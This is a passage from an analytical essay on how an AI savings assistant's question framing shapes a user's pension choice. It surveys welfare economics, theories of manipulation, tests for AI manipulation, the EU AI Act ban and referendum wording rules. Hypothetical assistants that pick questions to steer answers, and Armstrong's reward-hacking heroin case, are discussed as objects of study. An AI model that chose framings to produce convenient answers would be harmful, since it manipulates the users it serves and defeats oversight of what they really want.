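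### Respecting every answer

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They describe a choice situation as a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is anything that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone judging the outcome, such as a default, an anchor or the assistant's opening question. If C(X, d) is the set of options a person is willing to choose, then x is better than y, written x P* y, when

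y ∉ C(X, d) for every relevant situation (X, d) in which x and y are both available

Dana never chooses 0% when she could have 3% or 10%, so both are better than 0%. She chooses 3% over 10% after one question and the reverse after the other, so neither is better than the other, and the assistant may set either. Under ParetoUD, the answer depended on what Dana would save if the assistant did nothing. Bernheim and Rangel compare the options with each other, so 3% and 10% are both acceptable whatever her starting rate.

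They prove that their rule never ranks options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone who traded by it could not lose money the way Lichtenstein and Slovic's student could have. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without overruling some of the person's choices. Any rule that ranks 3% against 10% must therefore overrule one of Dana's answers.

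The rule doesn't require Dana to have a settled preference. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices can guide policy because they are choices, whether or not they reflect something deeper. But the rule's guidance becomes more ambiguous as the framing effect grows. If different anchors would lead someone to different choices, all those choices are acceptable under the rule. As the effect shrinks, the rule approaches ordinary welfare economics.

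### Discarding suspect answers

An economist can get a more definite result by leaving out some situations. 10% would rank above 3% if Dana's answer about spare money didn't count, and below it if her answer about life at 70 didn't count.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices made when the person misunderstood the options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right, and we don't conclude that they are indifferent to being run over. Evidence about what someone understood can come from outside the choice. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing a description, and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, making the writing hard to read, we have reason to trust the first choice.

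A short test of whether Dana understands the figures might be enough. If talking about spare money leaves her believing that a 3% contribution will replace most of her salary, the answer she gives under that framing is suspect. But if she understands the figures equally well under both framings, the test gives no reason to discard either answer.

Query theory makes this harder, because it holds that each question makes some reasons harder to recall. If that doesn't count as a failure of memory, both of Dana's answers count, and they still conflict. If it does, both answers are suspect, and Dana has given no other answer to use instead. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that, in such extreme cases, an economist could substitute the choices of similar people whose decisions are not suspect.

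Bernheim and Rangel leave the analyst to decide which view to take, but suggest labelling doubtful situations "provisionally suspect" so that critics can include them again and see whether the conclusion changes.

Asking Dana which of her two answers should count does not settle the question, because her reply is one more choice, with its own wording and timing. She might favour 3% if the conversation had just turned to her rent. Bernheim and Rangel point out that giving this choice authority over the earlier ones is itself an arbitrary judgement. Someone could then ask her which way of choosing between her answers she prefers, and so on without end.

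Choosing the answer a person gives most often doesn't work either. A questioner can invent endless variations on a question, so the most common answer would depend on who wrote the questions. A person may also think most clearly in a situation that rarely occurs.

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, applied the rule to American workplace pensions, where most people tend to stay at whatever default contribution rate their employer sets. They compared several explanations for this. If workers procrastinate or don't pay attention, the rule ranks the defaults fairly clearly, even when every frame counts. The best default is usually the highest rate that the employer matches.

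If the default acts as an anchor, the explanation closest to preference construction, the result is much more ambiguous. One way to narrow it is to judge outcomes only by what workers would choose in a "neutral" frame without an anchor. By that standard, the default makes little difference to workers' welfare, and the best default is zero because higher rates cost employers and the government money. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that "virtually any default contribution rate may be optimal", depending on the explanation and on which frames count. Their data seemed to favour anchoring.

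### Learning from people who don't switch

Many people would answer both of the assistant's questions the same way. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume that these consistent people choose what they really prefer, and show how to estimate their preferences even when each person has answered only one question.

The main example comes from a large American health care and insurance firm, which in 1998 began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Before the change, employees had to opt in, and 49.1% did. Afterwards they could opt out, but 85.9% stayed in.

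Suppose that the two groups of employees were alike, and that nobody would join only when joining was not the default. The 49.1% who opted in would then also have stayed in under automatic enrolment. The 14.1% who opted out would also have stayed out under the old system. Together, these consistent employees make up 63.2% of the total, and the share of them who prefer to enrol is

0.491 / (0.491 + 0.141) = 0.777

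The other 36.8% go along with the default, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. To extend the result to them, an economist needs an assumption about how people's preferences relate to whether they choose consistently. The simplest assumption is that they are unrelated, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. The table shows the results under this assumption and some alternatives.

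| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49% to 86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they follow the default because they have less at stake | 56% | 69% |

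Consistency independence probably fails here, because groups of employees who were more consistent were also keener to enrol. The 78% figure is therefore likely to be too high for everyone else. Goldin and Reck also warn that consistent choices can be mistaken. Someone who puts too much weight on the present may turn down the pension under both systems, and the method would count this as a real preference.

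To apply the method to Dana, the assistant could ask many savers one of its two questions at random and estimate how many of the consistent ones prefer 10% to 3%. Dana is inconsistent, so the assistant would have to infer her preference from consistent savers who resemble her. If 78% of them prefer 10%, then 10% is a sensible guess for Dana, provided she has a preference at all. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the view that inconsistent people have no preference that ought to count. On that view, the method applies only to consistent savers and gives no answer for Dana.

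### Looking for the preference behind the answers

A more ambitious approach is to work out what Dana would choose if she made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler rely on something like it when they defend nudges, which are changes of frame that steer people towards better choices. They say they aim to make people better off by those people's own judgement. Their standard is what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

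Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It expects economists to correct for the shell and recover what the agent wants, but they argue that nobody has explained how such an agent would form its preferences or shown that it exists.

They accept that purification makes sense in some cases. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, customers who choose a more expensive supplier are making a mistake. Other cases have no such standard for identifying a mistake. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Even if it is irrational for the values to differ so much, that doesn't show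 whether the first is too high or the second too low.

Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe who picks cake or fruit, whichever a cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but makes no errors of reasoning, knows every relevant fact and has perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If nothing he knows settles which matters more, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent item without making an error of reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do.

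If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and there would be little reason to attribute it to Joe. The same could be true of Dana. She could know exactly how large her future pension would be and what she would give up to get it, and still answer the two questions differently.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that they can, by relying on structural rationality (how well a person's attitudes fit together) instead of the process of reasoning. This may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't help Dana's assistant much, because she would be equally coherent whether she always preferred 3% or always preferred 10%.

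Infante and colleagues also see a form of purification in Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to discard suspect answers. The objection seems weaker there, because they don't assume the remaining answers will agree. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism.

### Valuing opportunity

Robert Sugden would judge Dana's situation by what she is able to choose rather than by how well the result satisfies her preferences. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004) starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, even for people whose preferences are incoherent. Richard Godden, reviewing Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, quotes the central principle that, as each citizen sees it, "more opportunity for that person is better than less".

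By this criterion, Dana would gain if her employer added a 6% option. She would lose if it removed the 0% option, even though she ranks 0% last under both questions. But the assistant's two questions offer her the same options, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one question to the other, or to object if the assistant asks whichever one suits it better.

Sugden's answer to worries about exploitation relies on markets. In the 2004 paper's model, rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational, and the resulting economy satisfies the criterion. Dana, however, has only one assistant, and no rival competes to offer her a better deal.

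Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies to Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach also has limitations. An example in Bernheim's earlier paper with Rangel suggests one. A shopper takes strawberry jam when only one other flavour is on offer, but leaves with nothing when there are 30. The larger selection gives the shopper more opportunity but doesn't obviously make them better off.

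*Taking psychology seriously* raises another objection, that people need certain capabilities, as well as opportunities, to feel in control of what they do. Dana, for instance, might need to know that her answer depends on the question. Sugden responds that his book takes a contractarian approach, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to. This approach puts opportunity before welfare and any feeling of control.

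### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward functions suit narrow tasks, but that an assistant with a broad role can't aim to satisfy people's preferences when those preferences change with the context. They argue that it should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

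A good human adviser who noticed that Dana's answer depended on how the question was framed would probably tell her. The standard for a savings assistant could require it to discuss both her current budget and her retirement before it sets a contribution. Designers could check whether the assistant had done this without deciding which of Dana's answers was the real one. But if she still had no steady preference afterward, the standard would also have to specify what the assistant should do.

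People would have to agree on the standard, and how they are consulted could influence what they agree to. Most savers would probably say yes if asked whether an assistant should protect them from poverty in old age, and also if asked whether it should respect their decisions about their own money. Which principle they put first when the two conflict may depend on which question they heard first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to ask people for judgements about norms rather than for their overall preferences, but the experiments that McDonald pooled show that framing can affect moral judgements too.

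The problem is still easier to manage than in Dana's conversation. The organisers can publish their questions and settle the standard before the assistant starts work, so the assistant can't steer the result. Savers, employers and pension companies have different interests, so each has a reason to object to wording that favours another, whereas Dana has nobody to object on her behalf. But the assistant would regain some influence if it had to interpret a vague phrase such as "good assistant" for itself, or learned the standard from people's ratings of its behaviour.

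### What each rule leaves to the learner

Each rule restricts what the assistant may do for Dana, but a learner that controls the conversation could still affect the result.

| Rule | What the assistant may set | How a learner could influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel, all answers count | 3% or 10% | Find new questions that lead Dana to other choices |
| Bernheim and Rangel, suspect answers discarded | Her choice in the answers that remain | Explain the figures badly before one question, so that her answer looks suspect |
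| Goldin and Reck | What consistent savers like her prefer | Choose which frames to compare and who counts as similar |
| Preference purification | What an error-free Dana would choose | Choose the model of her errors |
| Opportunity criterion | Whatever she picks | Ask whichever question it likes |
| Norms for its role | Whatever the agreed standard permits | Interpret the standard where it is vague |

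The first row is the most surprising, because Bernheim and Rangel designed their rule to respect people's choices. Under that rule, counting another situation can remove a ranking but never add one. Suppose the assistant finds that Dana chooses 0% after a question about her credit card debt. She has then chosen 0% when 3% and 10% were available, so neither counts as better than 0% anymore, and the assistant may set any of the three. The better a learner is at finding questions that change her answer, the more freedom it has under the rule. ParetoUD has the opposite effect, because every new version of Dana the assistant could bring about gets a veto.

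## When choosing an elicitation becomes manipulation

Many people would call an assistant manipulative if it searched for questions that changed Dana's answer just to gain more freedom under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. But any assistant that asks Dana what she wants has to word the question somehow, and every wording may affect her answer, so influencing her answer can't be wrong in itself.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

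Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, use this point to defend nudges. They imagine a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, arrange it to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own.

Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend that a cafeteria director arrange the food at random or in an order that makes customers gain weight. If the order has a large effect on what people take, they may have no earlier preference for the director to follow, so she may be unable to give them what they would choose on their own, even though that option sounds the most respectful. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should aim to make customers better off and leave them free to take something else.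 Employers face the same problem when they set a pension default.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, Dana's assistant can't avoid affecting her answer, but it can avoid choosing a question because of the answer it will produce.

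The reply shows that inevitability is a poor excuse, but it doesn't show that every deliberate choice of influence is wrong. A director who puts fruit first also chooses the order for its result, and few people would compare her to Jones. Something other than the intent to influence must separate the two, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

### Four accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest case is an imaginary subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without any thought. (Real ones probably don't work like that.) But most everyday manipulation leaves people thinking. Someone being guilt-tripped still deliberates, partly about the guilt. If the account covers every non-rational influence, it also counts dressing up for an interview and graphic smoking warnings as manipulation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo suggests that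 manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, making them respond badly. This explains the guilt trip, but it requires a standard for responding well.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically exploits weaknesses in how they decide, such as framing effects. An advertiser who waits for moments when a teenager feels insecure fits this definition, but a guilt trip doesn't, because its target usually knows what is going on. Defenders of the definition reply that people who notice the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so those who give in have been swayed by a bad reason, not manipulated.

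Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, finds this account unsatisfactory. Hidden influence can be innocent, as when a patient doesn't notice what a nurse does during an operation. And if manipulation must be hidden, its targets can end it just by noticing it, which encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

A third account, in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without cause. Peer pressure is harder to explain, because a teenager who accepts a cigarette may know what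 smoking does and what would happen if they refused. In later work, Noggle answers that people who yield to such pressure make a different mistake, which is to act against their own better judgement.

Klenk himself defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method of influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to make a person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals the person's reasons for it. They would have used the method even if it revealed none. For example, the designers of a meditation app act manipulatively if they send reminders to increase engagement without caring whether users have reason to meditate. The same reminders would not be manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate.

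This definition covers much ordinary selling, as well as parents getting small children to do things without explaining why. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is often permissible. But then we can no longer decide whether to object to something just by establishing that it is manipulative.

### Testing a system that has no human intentions

These accounts were designed for manipulation by people, and some depend on what the manipulator intends. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) break manipulation into four criteria in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and ask how researchers could measure each in an AI system.

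A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to their effects, and from those effects to the reward. If a path from an action to the reward passes through a person's state of mind, the system can gain by influencing that state of mind. For Dana's assistant, the path runs from the question to her answer, then to the payroll system's response, and then to the reward.

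The method requires the right diagram, which is often hard to draw. It can also miss language models that copy manipulative tactics from their training text, even though nothing in the reward encourages those tactics. A system may also have an incentive that it never learns to act on.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. Under one proposed test, a system intends a behaviour if it had alternatives and, by its own model of the world, none of them was better. Applying this test requires access to that model, which may exist only implicitly inside a neural network.

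A more practical test is to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether its questions change. Engineers could make Dana's payroll system reject requests for 3% instead of 10%, then retrain the assistant. If the assistant had asked about spare money because that question was clearer, it should keep asking it. If it switched to asking about life at 70, that would be good evidence that it chose questions for the answers they produced.

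**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them about it is unreliable because they may be mistaken about the system, and a question that suggests an influence encourages them to say they noticed it. A rough substitute is to test how well people understand the system, for example by having them predict what it will do. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that can mislead in some cases.

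*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, and measures its effects by changes in people's beliefs. That measure might miss Dana's case, because either question could leave her factual beliefs about pensions unchanged.

**Harm.** An action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Judging this again requires a baseline, and also a view about which outcome is better. Using people's initial state as the baseline is too strict, since it would count learning from the news as harm. Calling all intentional influence manipulative avoids the judgement, but then even a tutor whose students asked for its influence counts as manipulative.

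Researchers can thus test Dana's assistant for incentive and intent without deciding how much she should save, but they would have to decide that to test it for harm.

### Strawberries and heroin

It is difficult to settle whether an AI has harmed people by asking them afterwards whether they approve. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with two cases in his exchange with Rohin Shah about assistance games. In the first, someone feels sick at the thought of strawberries and says, correctly, that they wouldn't enjoy them. An AI knows that strawberries would become their favourite food after a few tries, and it talks them into trying some. In the second, an AI forces heroin on someone who didn't want it. Most people would accept the first and condemn the second, even though the person in each case ends up wanting what the AI gave them.

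A system that took every answer at face value could explain the heroin case with a single reward function:

R = I(asked first) × R(no heroin) + I(forced first) × R(heroin)

This has the same form as Armstrong's reward function for a patient's consent. If giving heroin to someone who craves it scores higher than leaving a sober person alone, the highest-scoring policy is to force heroin on the sober person and then ask whether they want it.

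Later approval can't distinguish the two cases, just as it couldn't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Later disapproval is more informative, because the person still objects to the influence after it has had every opportunity to make them approve of it.

It also helps to ask people beforehand, as in Pettigrew's test for nudges. The person who tried strawberries agreed to do so, and the person given heroin did not. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But Armstrong warns that forcing and arguing may be almost the same for a very powerful AI. If it could argue people into trying heroin, it would have their agreement before and after.

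One remaining difference would be that people can give up strawberries for a month and reconsider, while addiction makes that very hard. But somebody has to decide that this difference matters. Armstrong concludes that designers have to build in their judgement of what separates the two cases, because a record of what people said doesn't contain it.

Approval proves even less in Dana's case, because the assistant doesn't have to change her to get it. It could ask whether she is glad to have more money for her bills if it had set 3%, or whether she is glad to have provided for her old age if it had set 10%. She might well say yes to either. Her approval would carry more weight if she had considered both questions first and knew why the assistant had asked the one it did.

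### Four reasons for the same question

Suppose four assistants each ask Dana, "What can you spare?", and each time she asks for 3%. The first assistant tossed a coin to choose its question. The second chose the question that savers had understood best in tests. The third chose it because Dana had said she wanted to build up an emergency fund, which made her current budget relevant. The fourth chose it because 3% is easier to process.

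The four conversations could be identical word for word, and the question affects Dana the same way in each. The table shows which conversations would count as manipulative under each account of manipulation.

| Why the assistant chose the question | Does it bypass or subvert her reason? | Is it hidden influence? | Does it put her in a faulty state of mind? | Does it disregard her reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
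| Coin toss | No | No | No | Yes, but without aiming at an answer |
| Clarity | No | No | No | No |
| Her stated goal | No | Perhaps, if it doesn't tell her why it asked | No | No |
| Ease of processing | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Choosing the wording by coin flip takes no account of Dana's reasons, but Klenk's definition of manipulation also requires an aim, and the first assistant isn't trying to get any particular answer. Random wording is therefore a defence against the charge of manipulation. It still may not serve Dana well, because luck decides whether Dana saves 3% or 10%.

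Choosing the clearest question can still bias the answer. People may find a question about this month's bills easier to understand than one about life decades from now, and then the clearest question will tend to favour 3%. This bias would not in itself be manipulation. But if the designers noticed the pattern and kept the clarity test because it produced convenient answers, they would be doing much the same as the fourth assistant.

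The accounts disagree most about the third assistant. It serves Dana's goal, but it also influences her, perhaps without her noticing, and some defenders of the covertness account count well-meant hidden influence as manipulation. The assistant can avoid hiding its influence by saying, "I'm asking about your budget because you mentioned an emergency fund." It would still have to consider how it learned of that goal, because Dana may have named it in answer to an earlier question.

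Even if the third assistant did manipulate Dana, it might not have acted wrongly on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Helping her without manipulation would have been better, but many people would excuse the friend.

The fourth assistant is the one most people would object to, but two of the accounts don't easily explain why. Dana thinks about real bills, and her beliefs about them are true. A critic would have to know that 10% was the better answer to show that the question made her respond badly to her reasons or pay too much attention to the wrong ones. If she forms her preference while answering, there may be no fact about which answer was better.

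The other two accounts don't need one. Dana reasonably assumes that a savings assistant chooses its questions to help her, and the fourth assistant takes advantage of that assumption. (Noggle could object to this false belief too, though it is about the assistant, not her pension.) On Klenk's account, the assistant is manipulative because it would have asked the question whether or not doing so revealed any of her reasons.

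These two accounts lead to different conclusions if the assistant admits that it is asking because 3% is easier to process. The influence is then no longer hidden, but the assistant is still disregarding her reasons. The question might still sway her, since warnings did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants in the experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe. Klenk's account therefore seems the best fit for constructed preferences, despite its breadth.

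Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could meet this standard, because most of them couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. Today's language models can set out the reasons for and against a choice, so the greater obstacle now is what their training rewards. A system rewarded only for satisfying requests gets no reward for showing people their reasons, unless doing so happens to produce requests it can satisfy.

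### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
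3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. The law firm Freshfields adds that significant harm can be financial or psychological as well as physical.

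Other parts of the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* favour companies. They call for a narrow reading of the bans, partly because breaking them carries the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But they also say that a chatbot's provider should build in safeguards before release if the chatbot is reasonably likely to manipulate people in significantly harmful ways.

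It is hard to say how authorities will treat borderline cases. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it apply only from August 2026. When the Commission consulted member states for its May 2026 report, most saw no need to change the list of banned practices, and they pointed out that there was little practical experience to draw on.

Dana's fourth assistant might meet the second condition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests interpreting "purposefully" in terms of a system's incentives, intent and covertness. It defines intent as a systematic pattern of behaviour that brings about an outcome. If the assistant changed its question when the payroll rules changed, that would be evidence of such a pattern.

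The third condition is harder to meet. Dana knows what her options are, and nobody has lied to her about them. A regulator would have to argue that she couldn't make an informed decision without also knowing that her answer depended on the question.

Preference construction makes the fourth condition ambiguous, because what Dana would otherwise have decided depends on what the assistant would otherwise have asked. She would have chosen 10% if the alternative was the question about life at 70, but she would have had an even chance of choosing 3% if the alternative was to pick between the two questions by coin toss. The ban also covers effects on groups, for which better evidence could be gathered. A regulator could have the assistant ask each saver one of the two questions at random and count how many more choose 3% after the first. But the regulator would still have to decide which question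 to treat as normal.

Significant harm is probably the biggest obstacle. The $280 a month that Dana doesn't put into her pension comes to about $100,000 over 30 years, before any investment returns. But she can spend that money instead, so she is worse off only if saving it would have been better for her, and her two answers conflict on that.

On a narrow reading, then, the ban probably doesn't cover the fourth assistant. It would be more likely to cover an assistant that used the same method to lead people into ruinous loans, because the harm would be clear whichever question they heard. According to the guidelines, a system outside the ban can still break consumer or data protection law.

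The Act has another gap for value learners. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't apply to research, development or testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company could therefore word its questions to steer annotators toward convenient answers, and the ban would apply only to what the finished system did with those answers.

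## Rules for neutral wording in referendums and surveys

A company that words its questions to steer annotators is in much the same position as a government that calls a referendum, because both write the question and care about the answer. Governments have had this conflict of interest for much longer, and some countries have set up institutions to restrain it. Survey researchers have rules too, partly because clients who pay for a poll often hope for a particular result.

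### How the UK tests a question

In the UK, a referendum question goes through five steps before it reaches the ballot paper:

1. Whoever introduces the referendum bill, usually the government, writes the question.
2. The Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, considers the wording. Section 104 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires it to publish any views it has on whether the question is intelligible, soon after the bill's introduction.
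3. The Commission collects evidence. The Electoral Commission describes talking to voters across the UK, asking experts on accessibility and plain language for advice, and inviting the views of parties and campaigners.
4. It compares the wording with its published guidelines. The question should be clear, simple, to the point and unambiguous, according to a statement on Parallel Parliament (2013), a site that republishes parliamentary records. It should also be neutral. The Electoral Commission applies its guidelines to the preamble and the answer options as well as the question.
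5. Parliament decides. Before the Scottish referendum, The Herald reported that politicians didn't have to follow the Commission's advice, but that constitutional experts thought it would be unusual to ignore it.

The table shows how the Commission responded to three proposed questions.

| Proposed question | Main problem | Question on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country? | "Do you agree" could lead people towards Yes | Should Scotland be an independent country? |
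| Do you think that the UK should be a member of the EU? (2013) | A few people didn't know that it already was | None, because the bill failed |
| Should the UK remain a member of the EU? (2015) | It mentioned only one of the two outcomes, and some people thought it biased | Should the UK remain a member of the EU or leave the EU? |

To test the Scottish question, researchers interviewed 203 people individually and held ten focus groups with another 62 (Ipsos, *Referendum on Scottish Independence*). The Commission concluded that people found the question easy to understand and weren't misled by it, but that there were substantial concerns about its neutrality (Scottish Constitutional Futures Forum, 2013). The Scottish Government accepted the new wording almost at once.

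The EU question took longer to settle. In 2013 the Electoral Commission said that asking whether the UK should "remain" a member would clear up the confusion but leave some perceived bias (New Statesman, 2013). The government used that wording in its 2015 bill. The Commission then advised the government to drop Yes and No and put both outcomes on the ballot. Its chair said in a statement published by the Law Society of Scotland that voters had understood the question, but some voters and campaigners felt it was unbalanced. Parliament accepted the change.

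Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions for the future conduct* objects that this reasoning is not specific to the EU. If a Yes/No question is biased because it mentions only one option and gives that side the more positive answer, then Scotland's question, which the Commission had approved, was biased too.

### What focus groups miss

The 265 people who helped test the Scottish question could say whether it seemed biased, but not how much it changed their answers. People are often unaware of what influences them. Researchers can measure the effect with a split-sample test, in which they randomly give each person one version of a question and compare the groups' answers. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll, which has run such tests on ballot questions in Pennsylvania, explains that random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the wording they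 see.

Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions his own polls and opposed Scottish independence, tried three wordings. Lord Ashcroft Polls (2013) gives the results.

| Wording | For independence | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country? | 41% | 59% |
| The same, with "or disagree" added | 39% | 61% |
| Should Scotland become an independent country, or should it remain part of the UK? | 33% | 67% |

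Ashcroft calls the effect of "or disagree" potentially crucial in a close campaign, but it could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share who give the answer. Detecting a fall from 41% to 39% takes about 9,400 people per group. Detecting a fall from 41% to 33% takes about 570, so the effect of naming both outcomes is more believable. The Commission made that change for the EU vote. For Scotland it made the other change, which seems to matter less.

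Removing "Do you agree" may still have been right. The Electoral Commissioner for Scotland told The Courier that a referendum question must be neutral and that people must be able to see that it is. A losing side has less reason to reject the result if it accepted the question beforehand. But perceived neutrality is a poor test when people have strong views. The Scottish Affairs Committee of the UK Parliament complained that the proposed question was biased, yet described its own inquiry as one into "separation", the term opponents of independence preferred.

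Scotland voted against independence by 55% to 45%. The UK voted to leave the EU by 52% to 48%. That margin is small enough that a different question might have changed the result, but nobody can tell because every voter saw the same question.

### Quebec and the Clarity Act

Nicola McEwen, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out a limit on what any wording can achieve. She argued in *A Question of Fairness?* that even the revised Scottish question was ambiguous because it left open what being an independent country would involve.

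Quebec's government used a similar ambiguity in 1995. It asked voters whether Quebec should become sovereign after formally offering Canada a new economic and political partnership, and referred them to a bill and to an agreement that politicians had signed in June. Voters who wanted the partnership but would have hesitated over a complete break had a reason to vote Yes. The proposal lost by about one percentage point.

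In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court held that a clear majority on a clear question would give secession democratic legitimacy (CBA Alberta, 2026). It left politicians to decide what "clear" meant. The Clarity Act of 2000 gives the House of Commons 30 days after a province releases its referendum question to decide whether the question is clear. The Act rules out questions that only seek a mandate to negotiate or that combine secession with other options, such as a partnership. If the House finds a question unclear, the federal government may not negotiate secession on the basis of the result.

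A province can therefore still ask whatever it likes, but it gains less from a vague question. Unlike the UK's approach, this one leaves the wording alone and removes the reward for a misleading question. The drawback is that the House of Commons has its own interest in the outcome, so it could declare a clear question unclear because most of its members want the province to stay.

### The dispute in Alberta

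Alberta's argument over wording began with two petitions. Thomas Lukaszuk, a former deputy premier, collected more than 404,000 signatures for the question "Do you agree that Alberta should remain within Canada?" Separatists asked people whether they agreed that Alberta should "cease to be a part of Canada" and become an independent state, in the version quoted by ABLawg (2026), a University of Calgary law blog. Each campaign put its preferred outcome after "Do you agree", the phrase rejected after the Scottish test.

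The courts twice stopped the separatist question for reasons unrelated to its neutrality. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), a judge found in December 2025 that the proposed referendum contravened Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms and historic treaties with First Nations, and in May 2026 another judge set aside the approval of a substantially similar question, partly because nobody had consulted the First Nations. Between the two rulings, the provincial government changed the law so that the election agency no longer had to consider whether a petition's question was constitutional, according to the Calgary Journal.

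Premier Danielle Smith then announced the government's own question. Voters could choose between Alberta remaining a province and the government starting the legal process to hold a binding referendum on separation. Fluker (2026), in *2026 Referendum*, explains that Alberta's cabinet can order a referendum, and the province has no counterpart to the UK's independent test.

Smith said the government had kept Lukaszuk's question and only defined what a No would mean. Lukaszuk said it was the premier's question and was misleading (CP24, *'Our question is not on the referendum'*, 2026). Smith had a point, because a No to remaining in Canada could have meant several things. But with the definition added, the two options are not mutually exclusive, as Wesley (2026) observes in *Ten Questions, One Real Decision*. Someone could want Alberta to stay in Canada and also want a binding vote.

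Polls suggested that the official wording was slightly better for the separatists than a plain choice between leaving and staying. Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) reported these figures from May:

| Question | Stay | Leave, or start the process |
|---|---|---|
| Official wording | 60% | 35% |
| Leave or stay | 67% | 30% |

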